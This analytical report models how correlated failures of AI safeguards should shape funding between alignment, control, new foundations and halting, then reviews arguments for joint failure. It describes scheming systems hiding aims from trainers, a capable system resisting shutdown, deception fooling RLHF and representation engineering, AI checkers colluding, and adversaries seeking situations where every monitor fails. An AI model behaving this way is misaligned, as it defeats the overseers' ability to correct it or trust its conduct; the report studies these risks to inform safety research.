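# How beliefs about whether AI safeguards fail together shape the division of research between control, alignment and halting

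## What is being divided, and what does it mean for safeguards to fail together?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its branches have little in common beyond that aim. Some researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and others build ways to restrict and monitor systems whose goals nobody can vouch for. A small number look for methods that do not exist yet. Other people argue that companies should stop building more capable systems until safety work has caught up. All of these efforts draw on a limited pool of money and trained people, and how to divide it is an open question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out priorities discussed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, partly to inform research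 funding.

Suppose a funder has a fixed budget to divide between alignment, control and monitoring, new foundations, and work towards a halt. The best split depends partly on whether the existing safeguards would fail separately or together. A safeguard is any measure, built into an AI system or placed around it, meant to prevent the system from causing serious harm. When safeguards fail separately, each one catches most of what gets past the others, but many safeguards that fail together may protect little better than one.

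### Four ways to spend the budget

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. Control covers measures that aim to keep outcomes acceptable even if the system is misaligned and works against those measures. The forum post *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* compares both to how a hedge fund protects its trading strategies. As with alignment, the fund interviews candidates carefully and makes the office pleasant so that its traders don't want to leave with the strategies. A fund that relied on good hiring alone would look foolish to its competitors, so funds also use control measures, such as stopping traders from copying strategies to a USB stick, keeping work computers in the building and paying somebody to look out for theft.

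Monitoring, which is usually one part of control, means watching a system's actions, outputs or internal states for signs of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for misalignment, which starts with training that should produce an aligned model, then adds monitoring and limits on access on the assumption that the model may be an untrusted insider. "Control" also has a wider sense. In the glossary of Casper and colleagues, it covers any observation of and intervention in a finished system, without assuming that the system resists. The narrower sense, which allows for resistance, matters more to the funder because that kind of control has to work when alignment has failed.

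New foundations are alignment research that aims to work even if all present methods fail. Similarly, a health service whose antibiotics still cure most infections may pay chemists to look for a new class of drug, since bacteria could become resistant to all the old ones. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes its project as such a backup plan. ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of why neural networks behave as they do, and then use those explanations in training. Shah and colleagues keep such long-range work separate from their main plan but consider it worth some investment. Their examples include agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) and formal methods.

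Halting means stopping or deliberately slowing the development of more capable systems. Similarly, an aviation authority may ground an aircraft type after unexplained crashes, which doesn't fix the aircraft but gives investigators time. Money for a halt would go largely to political and institutional work, but some technical work is needed too. Casper and colleagues list hardware mechanisms that companies or states could use to prove they are keeping their commitments, and an agreement to slow down would probably need something like them.

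These options overlap. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, serves both alignment and monitoring. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists among its uses tracking internal activations in deployed models, which is monitoring, and studying how models represent human preferences, which could improve alignment training. Christiano places the most ambitious interpretability research beside ARC's own, which makes it a candidate for new foundations. These classifications affect any count of who works on what. In a comment under *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, a reader objected that the post counted ARC's theorists as alignment researchers but left out people who build on current interpretability methods. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* divides the field differently, into capability restraint,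 instruction-following, value alignment, control and risk awareness.

A research budget goes further when one tool serves two safeguards, but a flaw in that tool then weakens both. For example, an interpretability tool might be used to shape a model during training and then to monitor it in use. Shah and colleagues therefore want monitoring to be "decorrelated" from training techniques, since the main purpose of a monitor is to catch the failures that training did not remove.

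### Joint failure and conditional failure

Developers already combine safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of safety-trained models that run with input filters, output filters and other content monitors. Engineers call this principle defence in depth. A safety claim based on it relies on layered assurance, meaning that several safeguards support the claim, so the failure of one is not enough for disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up.

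The chance that all safeguards fail together depends heavily on how correlated their failures are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work out two extreme cases for ten techniques that each have a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If each technique always fails whenever any other does, that chance is one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

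Real safeguards presumably lie somewhere between. Joint failure is the failure of two or more safeguards in the same situation, and the quantity to ask about is a conditional probability: how likely is the second safeguard to fail, given that the first has failed? With A and B for the two failures,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If the safeguards are independent, learning that A has happened leaves the probability of B where it was. If they share a weakness, it goes up. For two safeguards that each fail with probability p, the correlation r between their failures measures how far it goes up. Score a safeguard 1 when it fails and 0 when it holds. The score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and r is the excess of P(A and B) over p², divided by that variance. Rearranging gives

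P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p),

and dividing by p gives

P(B given A) = p + r(1 − p).

For safeguards that each fail one time in ten (p = 0.1), the results are:

| Correlation r | Probability that the second fails, given that the first has | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

When each safeguard has a 10 per cent chance of failing, a correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the risk that both fail, from 1 per cent under independence to 3.7 per cent. The second safeguard is still worth having, since without it the risk would be 10 per cent. The proportional increase is larger for better safeguards. At p = 0.01, both fail in one case out of 10,000 under independence and in about 31 with a correlation of 0.3, because the p² term shrinks much faster than the correlation term. The correlation can also be negative. At p = 0.1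 the lowest possible value is about −0.11, which means the two safeguards never fail together, as would happen if a monitor caught every failure of training.

For a content filter in daily use, engineers can measure p as a frequency over many requests, but for a future system that nobody has built, both p and r are degrees of belief. The formula also applies only to two safeguards with equal failure rates. If the rates differ, the probability that both fail cannot exceed the lower rate. With three or more safeguards, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail at once, so an assessor also needs a view about common causes, meaning single conditions that defeat several safeguards together.

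### Shared weaknesses, weak safeguards and failed projects

A high rate of joint failure does not by itself show that safeguards share a weakness. Two safeguards with a failure rate of p = 0.1 each and a correlation of r = 0.3 fail together in 3.7 per cent of cases. So do two independent safeguards that each fail about 19 per cent of the time. The joint rate alone cannot distinguish these pairs, but the conditional probability can. In the correlated pair, the second safeguard fails 37 per cent of the time when the first has failed, against 10 per cent overall. In the independent pair, the figure is about 19 per cent either way. Halving the failure rate of either independent safeguard halves the joint risk, whereas improving one of the correlated safeguards may do little unless the improvement reaches the cases in which both fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers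 who try to bypass safeguards still succeed at a high rate, which is compatible with either a shared weakness or safeguards that each fail often independently.

Two safeguards can also share a weakness without always failing together. Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, so even when two techniques share such a condition, one can still work when the other fails. Suppose the condition holds in a fifth of all situations, each safeguard then fails half the time, independently of the other, and neither fails otherwise. Each safeguard fails in 10 per cent of situations, and both fail in 5 per cent. The correlation between their failures is about 0.44, which is a serious weakness but far from the extreme case in which the second safeguard is useless.

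For a funder choosing research projects, failure means that a project produces no usable safeguard. Christiano gives ARC roughly a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and he defends the work partly by arguing that, among many equally promising projects, some would succeed. This argument relies on the projects succeeding or failing independently. Ten independent projects with a 10 per cent chance each have about a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success, but that falls to 10 per cent if they all succeed or fail together because they rely on the same assumption.

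Correlation therefore hurts a portfolio of research bets too, but the funder should not infer one kind of correlation from the other. Two projects can both succeed and still produce safeguards with the same flaw, while two that collapse because they could not hire anyone provide no evidence about how the safeguards already in use would behave. The consequences of failure also differ. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet is a losing one, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. The loss is then money and researchers' time, whereas people may learn that a deployed safeguard has failed only from the harm it should have prevented.

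Dung and Mai raise a useful middle case, in which developers can keep an alignment method in reserve and switch to it when conditions change. A reserve method does not have to run alongside the others, so it adds nothing to today's stack. It helps only if somebody notices that the current methods are failing while there is still time to switch. Much research on new foundations, if it succeeds, would probably be valuable as a source of reserve methods.

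### Random breakdown and an intelligent opponent

The formula treats dangerous situations as if they arrived by chance, which is reasonable for some harms. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Nobody wanted the outage, and they expect ordinary engineering practices such as testing to make such mistakes much rarer. They distinguish these mistakes from misuse, where the user is an adversary, and from misalignment, where the AI system is the adversary. The clearest case of misalignment is scheming, in which a system deliberately conceals aims that conflict with those of its developers.

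An opponent can look for a situation in which every safeguard is weak. If two independent safeguards each fail in a tenth of 10,000 possible situations, both fail in about 100 of them. When the situation is picked at random, the risk that both fail is 1 per cent. But an opponent that knows which 100 they are can pick one every time, so both safeguards will almost certainly fail, even though the correlation across all situations is zero. Low correlation in ordinary testing is therefore weak evidence that safeguards won't fail together against an opponent with good information.

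An opponent without that information is much worse off, because it has to guess. If failed attempts have no consequences, 300 random tries give it about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If the first failed attempt exposes it, and people act on the alarm, its chance drops back to 1 per cent. The opponent's chance of success therefore depends heavily on what it can learn about the safeguards without giving itself away. Security specialists use the term "defender's dilemma" for the problem that a defender has to close every hole while an attacker needs only one. Shah and colleagues accept this but point out that security work has made holes much more expensive for human attackers to find, and they expect that similar work can substantially hinder a misaligned AI system.

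Something like a search can also happen without intent. If developers repeatedly choose the version of a model that sets off a monitor least often, they may end up with the version whose bad behaviour is hardest to detect. Shah and colleagues raise this possibility but expect the effect to be minor in practice. Even so, the failures that remain after such selection are not a random sample, which blurs the line between accidental and adversarial failure.

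Whether the research faces an opponent matters to a funder choosing between alignment and control. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, a forum post, argues that control faces a powerful AI system that optimises for its overseers' failure, while alignment researchers work with algorithms and data. Its author considers the reply that training exerts a similar pressure against alignment, but finds it overstated. The contrast seems right for a system that already schemes, but is less clear for one still in training if that system can already recognise what its trainers want to see.

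### When another layer is a poor purchase

Two safeguards are not always better than one, even without an opponent. Suppose the same money buys either one safeguard that fails 3 per cent of the time or two that each fail 10 per cent of the time. By the formula, the pair is better only if the correlation between their failures is below about 0.22. An opponent strengthens the case for the single, stronger safeguard. A burglar who can pick every lock of a certain grade will get through five of them almost as easily as one, so the householder would have done better to buy one lock of a higher grade.

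Extra layers interact, give an attacker more parts to exploit, and make the whole system harder to reason about. A very small budget may not be enough for several layers. One researcher who divides the week among five safeguards, for example, may finish none. But there are good reasons to spread funding across safeguards. Returns to any one line of work usually diminish, and different safeguards can use people with different skills. A layer that fails may still delay an attack or raise an alarm. It is also hard to know that a single safeguard is strong, since the argument for its strength can contain an unnoticed mistake.

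If the funder does pay for a further layer, the protection it adds depends a good deal on what it has in common with the others. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences for AI systems that act on learned models of their surroundings, distinguishes defence in depth from simple duplication. Safeguards should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component does not defeat every layer. A second monitor that reads the same inputs, runs on a copy of the same model and answers to the same team would have little of this independence.

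## How does a belief about joint failure change the value of more research?

A funder who suspects that alignment and control share a weakness still has to decide how much money to move in response. To decide, the funder needs to compare marginal values, meaning how much one more unit of effort in each area reduces risk. A model with three probabilities shows how marginal value depends on joint failure. The model is an illustration made for this report, and its round numbers are not estimates for any real AI system.

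### A model with one common cause

Imagine a company that is about to deploy a system capable of causing a catastrophe. The company has trained the system to be aligned and has put control measures around it. With probability c, the shared-failure probability, a common cause defeats both safeguards. It might be a false belief about how the system works, on which both safeguards depend. If there is no common cause, alignment fails with probability a and control fails with probability b, independently of each other. A catastrophe happens only if both fail, so the risk is

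R = c + (1 − c)q, where q = ab.

Suppose a and b are both 0.2, so q = 0.04. If c is 0.01, about four-fifths of the risk comes from independent failures that coincide. If c is 0.25, almost nine-tenths comes from the common cause. The funder can pay for research that improves control and halves b, or for research that halves c.

| | c = 0.01 | c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk R before any new research | 0.0496 | 0.28 |
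| Reduction from halving b | 0.0198 | 0.015 |
| Reduction from halving c | 0.0048 | 0.12 |

When c is 0.01, improving control reduces risk about four times as much as working on the common cause, but when c is 0.25, working on the common cause reduces risk eight times as much as improving control. These values of c correspond to correlations of about 0.04 and 0.5 between the safeguards' failures, so neither is extreme.

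### When work on the common cause is the better buy

Halving b halves q, which reduces R by (1 − c)q/2. Halving c reduces R by slightly less than c/2, because the safeguards can still fail independently in the cases where the common cause no longer strikes. The reduction is c(1 − q)/2. If halving c costs k times as much as halving b, the funder should compare c(1 − q)/2k with (1 − c)q/2. Work on the common cause is the better buy when

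c/(1 − c) > k · q/(1 − q).

At equal cost (k = 1) this simplifies to c > q. Any equal proportional cut, such as 10 per cent off b or 10 per cent off c, leads to the same inequality as halving. The table gives the value of c above which work on the common cause is the better choice.

| Existing safeguards | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fails 10 per cent of the time (q = 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
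| Each fails 20 per cent of the time (q = 0.04) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Each fails 50 per cent of the time (q = 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The first column gives failure rates when the common cause is absent. The better the ordinary safeguards are, the sooner it becomes worthwhile to look for something that could defeat them all. A company whose safeguards each fail half the time should usually improve them first.

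The cost ratio k also has to reflect the chance that research fails. Suppose one project is certain to halve b, and another at the same price has a 10 per cent chance of halving c. The second project's expected gain is a tenth of what it would be with certain success, so k is 10. Christiano also put the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at roughly 10 per cent, though achieving them might do much more than halve c. People who agree about c can therefore still disagree about the budget because they differ on what research on a common cause can achieve.

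Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some alignment work. Dung and Mai point out that training on human ratings makes models more helpful as well as less offensive. If a company would have paid for such work anyway, a charity that pays for it reduces R by less than the formula suggests. But R also leaves out some benefits of ordinary safeguards, such as preventing smaller everyday harms.

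Both gains change linearly with c, so the funder needs to estimate only its average. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that there is no common cause, and otherwise thinks c is 0.5, should act as if c were 0.05, which is above the threshold of 0.04 for equal costs. A person can therefore think joint failure unlikely and still be right to favour work on the common cause.

### What a higher c does to alignment, control and halting

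Halving a reduces R by the same amount as halving b, whatever the value of c. A higher c lowers the value of ordinary alignment and control work in the same proportion, so by itself it is no reason to move money from one to the other. If control is cheaper to improve than alignment at c = 0.01, it is still cheaper at c = 0.25.

By contrast, a belief that alignment is likely to fail on its own is an argument for control, because each percentage point off b reduces R by (1 − c)a percentage points, which grows with a. But if the reason alignment is likely to fail would also make control fail, it counts toward c and doesn't support control.

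When c rises from 0.01 to 0.25, the gain from halving b falls by only about a quarter, from 0.0198 to 0.015. The share of total risk that halving b removes falls much further, from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. Ordinary research becomes nearly worthless only as c approaches 1, although no amount of it can bring R below c.

This comparison kept a and b at 0.2 while c rose, which made each safeguard less reliable overall. A funder might instead know from testing that each safeguard fails 20 per cent of the time in total, and be unsure only how often the failures coincide. A higher c then means that a and b must be lower. If c is 0.1, both are about 0.11, and halving b reduces risk by only 0.0056, compared with 0.02 when c is zero. So when total failure rates are fixed, even a moderate belief in shared failure removes most of the value of ordinary work.

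Research can address a common cause of failure by removing it or by adding a safeguard that it doesn't affect. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are uncorrelated with the others, even over a more reliable one that shares their weaknesses. In the model, whether this is right depends on c, the probability that the common cause is present. Suppose the funder can add either a weak safeguard that fails 40 per cent of the time, regardless of the common cause, or a strong one that always fails when the common cause is present and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. At c = 0.25, the weak safeguard reduces the risk from 0.28 to about 0.11, while the strong one reduces it only to about 0.25. The strong one is better only if c is below roughly 0.023.

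A halt reduces exposure to both terms of R, because a system that nobody builds cannot cause harm. Avoiding half of all dangerous deployments would save 0.0248 per planned deployment at c = 0.01 and 0.14 at c = 0.25. It would be worth spending up to 1.25 times as much on such a halt as on halving b in the first case, and more than nine times as much in the second. These figures assume that the company never makes those deployments. A pause followed by the same deployment with the same safeguards does not change R, so the value of a pause depends on what people do during it.

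### Redundant barriers and successive hurdles

Alignment and control are redundant barriers in the model, because one of them is enough to prevent the catastrophe. In other situations several things must all go right, like hurdles that a runner has to clear one after another. Dependence between failures has the opposite effect there. Take two barriers or two hurdles, each with a 20 per cent chance of failure:

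| | Independent failures | Fully dependent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant barriers: probability that both fail | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Successive hurdles: probability of passing both | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Dependence concentrates failures in fewer situations without changing their average number. This makes disaster more likely with barriers, where it takes two failures in the same situation, but less likely with hurdles, where one failure is enough and concentrating failures leaves more situations with none.

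*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) studies AI agents that work through a task in steps, and gives an example with two steps that each fail 5 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one step fails is 9.75 per cent and the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent. With the correlation measured in the paper, the chance of at least one failure falls to about 8.3 per cent and the chance of both failing rises to about 1.7 per cent. The correlation therefore makes a task that needs both steps about 15 per cent less likely to fail, but makes a redundant pair, which fails only if both steps fail, 6.7 times as likely to fail.

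With more than two steps, positive correlation between every pair does not guarantee the benefit. The same paper constructs a case in which every pair is positively correlated, yet the whole sequence fails 96 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent if the steps were independent.

AI safety has both structures. Alignment and control back each other up, but each works only if its method is sound and a company is willing to use it. Suppose each condition fails 10 per cent of the time. A safeguard then holds 81 per cent of the time if the conditions are independent and 90 per cent if they always fail together, so dependence within a single safeguard helps.

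Correlation is harmful when it links the failure of one safeguard to the failure of the other. If separate managers decide independently whether to use alignment and control, and the safeguards' other failures are also independent, both safeguards fail about 3.6 per cent of the time. If one manager decides for both and neglects both 10 per cent of the time, both fail 10.9 per cent of the time. The funder therefore needs to ask which failures are correlated. In this case, the best way to address the common cause would be to change the management, which would require no technical research.

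Avoiding disaster also requires every AI system in a series to be safe. The forum post *ai doom is not only disjunctive* starts from a risk of 5.25 per cent and raises it to about 25 per cent because developers will probably build many systems with human-level general abilities, even though the outcomes would be highly correlated. This estimate lies between independence, where five or six systems would be enough to reach 25 per cent, and full dependence, where the risk would stay at 5.25 per cent however many systems developers built.

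Repeated deployment can reverse the advice about where to spend. Suppose a company deploys ten systems in turn, with a and b still at 0.2, and the common cause is a lasting fact, such as a mistaken theory, that affects either all ten systems or none. The risk over the whole series is c + (1 − c)(1 − 0.96¹⁰). At c = 0.25, halving b cuts the risk by 0.114 and halving c cuts it by 0.083, so ordinary work reduces risk more. If the two cost the same, the value of c above which halving c is the better choice rises from 0.04 to about 0.31, because independent failures have ten chances to occur and the lasting fact counts only once. If the common cause arises afresh with each system, as a rushed launch might, the threshold stays at 0.04. These figures assume that the company learns nothing from one system to the next.

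### Spreading a budget across layers

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) considers a similar allocation problem across three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and making sure that some people survive and recover if it does. The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities that a threat gets past each layer, given that the earlier layers have failed. Halving any of these three probabilities halves the probability of extinction, so the paper advises funders to compare how many times they could halve each one with the same money.

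They add that a probability close to 100 per cent may be very hard to halve. For example, if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly be a global one. They would therefore spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food production rather than on trying to keep the catastrophe from becoming global.

A common cause also limits how much control research can reduce the risk. At c = 0.25, alignment fails 40 per cent of the time overall, and control fails in 70 per cent of those cases, so the risk is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Halving the 70 per cent would halve the risk, but research that halves b only lowers the 70 per cent to about 66 per cent, because the common cause is present in most of the cases where alignment fails.

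The safeguards have more room for improvement if the common cause weakens them without always defeating them. Suppose each safeguard fails 80 per cent of the time when the common cause is present, independently of the other. At c = 0.25 the total risk is then 0.19. Halving control's failure rate when the common cause is present reduces the total risk by 0.08, slightly more than the 0.075 reduction from halving the chance that the common cause is present. Control research that concentrates on situations where alignment has already failed can therefore be as valuable as work on the common cause.

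Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should go to all three layers if each has a decent chance of stopping the threat, because spending on any one layer has diminishing returns. They make an exception for small budgets, which may run out before a second layer becomes the better investment.

In the model, the funder should split spending between ordinary research and work on the common cause, even if every halving costs the same. Starting from c = 0.25 with k = 1, the funder should first halve c three times, which brings it to about 0.03, below the threshold. The next purchase should be ordinary research, and the two alternate from then on. With k = 10, c starts just below the threshold of 0.29, so ordinary research comes first. But one halving of b lowers the threshold to 0.17, which makes work on the common cause the better purchase. The funder should therefore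 reapply the rule after each purchase, because applying it once to the whole budget would put too much money into one kind of research.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider underlying risk factors, such as poor global governance, which weaken several defences but are not dangers in themselves. They leave open whether the next unit of money does more good against a specific risk, a group of risks or an underlying factor. For two safeguards, the threshold can be used to answer this question, but only by someone who already has a view about c and k.

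### When safeguards weaken one another

The model treats a, b and c as separate quantities that researchers can improve one at a time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between layers. They suggest, for example, that traffic restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment.

Nuclear security is a closer parallel. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to add guards at its nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that such efforts can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three mechanisms as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation, and simulates adding guards to a simplified security system. The results supported two of the three, including common-mode error. Such a simulation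 shows that a mechanism can work as described, but not how often it operates at real sites.

Each mechanism changes a different part of the model:

- **Common-mode error.** A new component can bring a new way for everything to fail at once, which raises c. Suppose the company adds a third safeguard that also fails 20 per cent of the time when there is no common cause. At c = 0.01, the addition does more harm than good if it raises c by more than about 3.2 percentage points. At c = 0.25 the limit is about 2.4 points.
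- **Social shirking.** People may take less care because they expect others to catch their mistakes. If better control halves b but makes the alignment team so complacent that a doubles, q stays the same and the money has bought nothing.
- **Overcompensation.** A company that feels safer may take more risks. Halving b at c = 0.01 reduces the risk per system from 0.0496 to 0.0298, but the company cancels this gain if it then deploys about two-thirds more systems.

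A new safeguard may also be hard to combine with the old ones. Dung and Mai note that several current methods fit easily into the usual sequence of broad training followed by alignment. Other methods are designed for models that acquire their abilities and alignment in the same process. Such a method might avoid the common cause and still be unusable alongside the present safeguards. The company would then have to replace them, losing whatever protection they gave.

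### When c changes as systems become more capable

A funder who looks only at today's systems may misjudge research that takes years. Suppose c is 0.01 for the current generation of systems, 0.05 for the next and 0.25 for the one after that, while a and b stay at 0.2. For the current generation alone, halving b through ordinary control work reduces risk about four times as much as halving c through work on the common cause. Over all three generations, halving b reduces the summed risk by about 0.054 and halving c reduces it by about 0.149, ignoring the chance that an early disaster ends the series. Work on the common cause is then the better investment even if it costs up to about 2.8 times as much.

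This result depends on how long each improvement lasts. If a control method works only for the current generation, its total gain drops to 0.0198, and work on the common cause is the better choice at up to about 7.5 times the cost. But today's research on a common cause may also become obsolete, particularly if nobody can study the condition that would defeat later systems' safeguards because it doesn't exist yet. More capable systems could also lower c by helping researchers find shared weaknesses, and control that keeps the early generations safe might give them time to do this.

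## Why might AI safeguards fail together, and why might they not?

Any estimate of c, the shared-failure probability, has to start from conditions that could plausibly defeat several safeguards at once. Researchers have proposed at least six: a rapid gain in capability, deception that starts early in training, a shared training process, work that is too hard to check, collusion between AI systems, and competition between companies. Each has a serious counterargument, usually that the condition would defeat some safeguards but not others.

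### A rapid gain in capability

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the most sweeping argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of abilities.) He predicts that fast gains in capability will break, at about the same time, many of the conditions that alignment depends on. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, which produced drives such as hunger and sexual desire. In the ancestral environment, these drives led to children. Then technology and culture changed in one fast burst, bringing contraception among other things, and many of the links between human drives and reproduction broke together.

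His colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), calls such a moment a "sharp left turn" and illustrates it with a fictional company, OpenMind. The company trains AI systems in video games and simulations to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters shut them down, to avoid stripping the landscape of resources, and to answer moral questions correctly. All of this works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training. Its reasoning stays accurate in the new situations, but the same change causes its acceptance of shutdown and its other restraints to fail together.

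Both men attribute the difference to what happens after a mistake. If a system has a false belief, its predictions fail, and training corrects the belief in much the same way whatever the task. If it has the wrong goal but behaves well in every training situation, nothing corrects the goal. Soares adds that a capable system has a practical reason to resist shutdown whatever its goal, because it can achieve very little once it is switched off. Better reasoning therefore makes the restraints less likely to hold.

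Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky thinks alignment is impossible, and they set a low standard for success. Both would accept an AGI with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares considers alignment a fairly normal scientific problem that almost nobody is working on in the right way. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but expects the first serious failure to leave no chance to try again. He also doubts that the field today could use a billion dollars well. In the model's terms, he believes c is high and ordinary funding would do little to lower it.

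### Which premises do critics dispute?

The argument depends on four premises: capabilities will quickly extend far beyond training, alignment will not extend with them, many of the worst problems will stay hidden until then, and nobody will be able to contain the resulting system. Steven Byrnes reviews much of the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025).

Quintin Pope, a critic Byrnes discusses, denies that human evolution gives any reason to expect a sudden jump. Humans can pass on far more of what they learn than other animals can, and AI language models already resemble humans in this respect, so Pope sees no comparable jump still to come. Byrnes replies that passing on ideas is only part of progress. People also select good ideas and keep building on them, and he expects a large change once AI systems can do all of this without help. He thinks the change will probably take longer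 than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but expects people to waste that time.

Pope and another critic, Beren Millidge, argue that alignment may extend further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI system that had learned human preferences could apply them to things that nobody can do yet. Byrnes accepts this for a system whose motivation is robust, but he doubts that motivation learned in training would survive a long series of discoveries that each give the system new ideas and options.

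Critics also interpret the evolutionary evidence differently. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that people still want children and have not died out, so natural selection may have succeeded better than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. Yudkowsky says human evolution is the only known case in which an outside optimisation process produced general intelligence. A single case whose outcome is disputed gives little reason for confidence either way.

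The premise about hidden problems is harder to assess. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky takes deception as his example and guesses, for lack of better information, that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would appear only after deception does. He agrees that it would help to produce these later problems deliberately in weaker systems, but only if researchers foresaw the right problems, created them in the right form and found solutions that still worked on stronger systems. The premise also makes the argument hard to test. Soares expects alignment scores to keep improving before the turn, so he counts good scores as little evidence against him. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems passing some capability threshold without a turn, but he can't specify the threshold in advance.

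The premise about containment matters most for the division between alignment and control, because without it a sharp left turn would defeat alignment training but leave control in place. Yudkowsky claims that containment can work only on relatively weak systems, partly because a much more capable system could manipulate its human operators. Byrnes notes that evolution is a poor guide here because nobody supervised early humans, whereas developers can watch an AI system while it runs, test it and inspect its internal states. He considers this an important difference, although he is sceptical that people will stay closely involved once systems make discoveries on their own.

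### Deception that starts early

Most training methods reward a system for its behaviour. A system with its own aims that understood its trainers would change them could behave well until nobody could correct it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, would then reward the pretence. So would reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another AI system rates the answers against written principles. Using both methods would add little protection, because both sets of ratings would be based on the same misleading behaviour.

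Representation engineering is a technique for finding and changing the internal patterns in a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Developers apply it after the model has gained its abilities, and Dung and Mai warn that a model that has already learned to deceive might be able to trick this technique too.

This argument is weaker if a tendency to deceive arises only late in training, because earlier training may already have given the model acceptable aims. Some techniques, such as debate, may also expose deception. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Dung and Mai count debate as resistant to deception, citing formal results in which honest strategies win. But those results rely on idealised assumptions and are weaker evidence than a successful test on a deceptive system would be.

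### A shared training process

Companies usually build a language model in stages. They pretrain it on a very large dataset, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply RLHF. Techniques that fit into this sequence are cheap and easy to combine, but they all build on the same pretrained model, including any flaws it has. Dung and Mai give the example of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in many unrelated areas. Wang and colleagues traced this to internal representations of "evil" characters that the models had learned in pretraining. If such representations survive all the later stages, several techniques share the same hidden weakness.

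There is less evidence that the techniques would fail together. The experiments on emergent misalignment used models trained with RLHF. Dung and Mai plausibly extend the result to RLAIF, since the two methods provide similar feedback and use the same kind of algorithm, but they acknowledge that the question is open. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that three standard methods together could fail to remove a hidden harmful behaviour. Finding the cause of a shared weakness can also suggest a remedy. Representation engineering might suppress the "evil" characters, and a method without the usual pretraining might never produce them.

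### Work that is too hard to check

Much of alignment training relies on checking an answer being easier than producing one. RLHF needs people who can recognise a good answer, and RLAIF needs an AI system that can. When checking is about as hard as doing the work, both kinds of feedback become unreliable, probably on many of the same tasks. Yudkowsky adds in the MIRI essay that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that learns from them faithfully also learns the errors. He also claims that if people can fully foresee the effects of an AI system's plan, the system must be much weaker than they are in that area. He therefore thinks the most valuable plans are the ones that nobody can check.

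But the gap closes sooner in some fields than in others. Byrnes points to proof assistants, programs that can confirm a formal mathematical proof with complete confidence, however hard it was to find. Nothing similar exists for law, military strategy or deciding how to deploy AGI safely, so this reply is weakest where mistakes would do the most harm.

Imperfect checking may also be enough for some purposes. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, and Burns and colleagues found that the model could outperform its supervisor, though not on all tasks. Representation engineering doesn't depend on the gap, according to Dung and Mai. An overseer can also reject any work it can't check, though this means losing some good work.

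### Collusion between AI systems

AI systems used to check other AI systems might cooperate with them instead. RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate all use more than one AI system, and Dung and Mai list collusion as a possible failure of each. The systems may be closely related, since RLAIF can work even when both roles start from the same model. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced systems to reach agreements by reasoning about one another's code. Twenty systems with different goals might then cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

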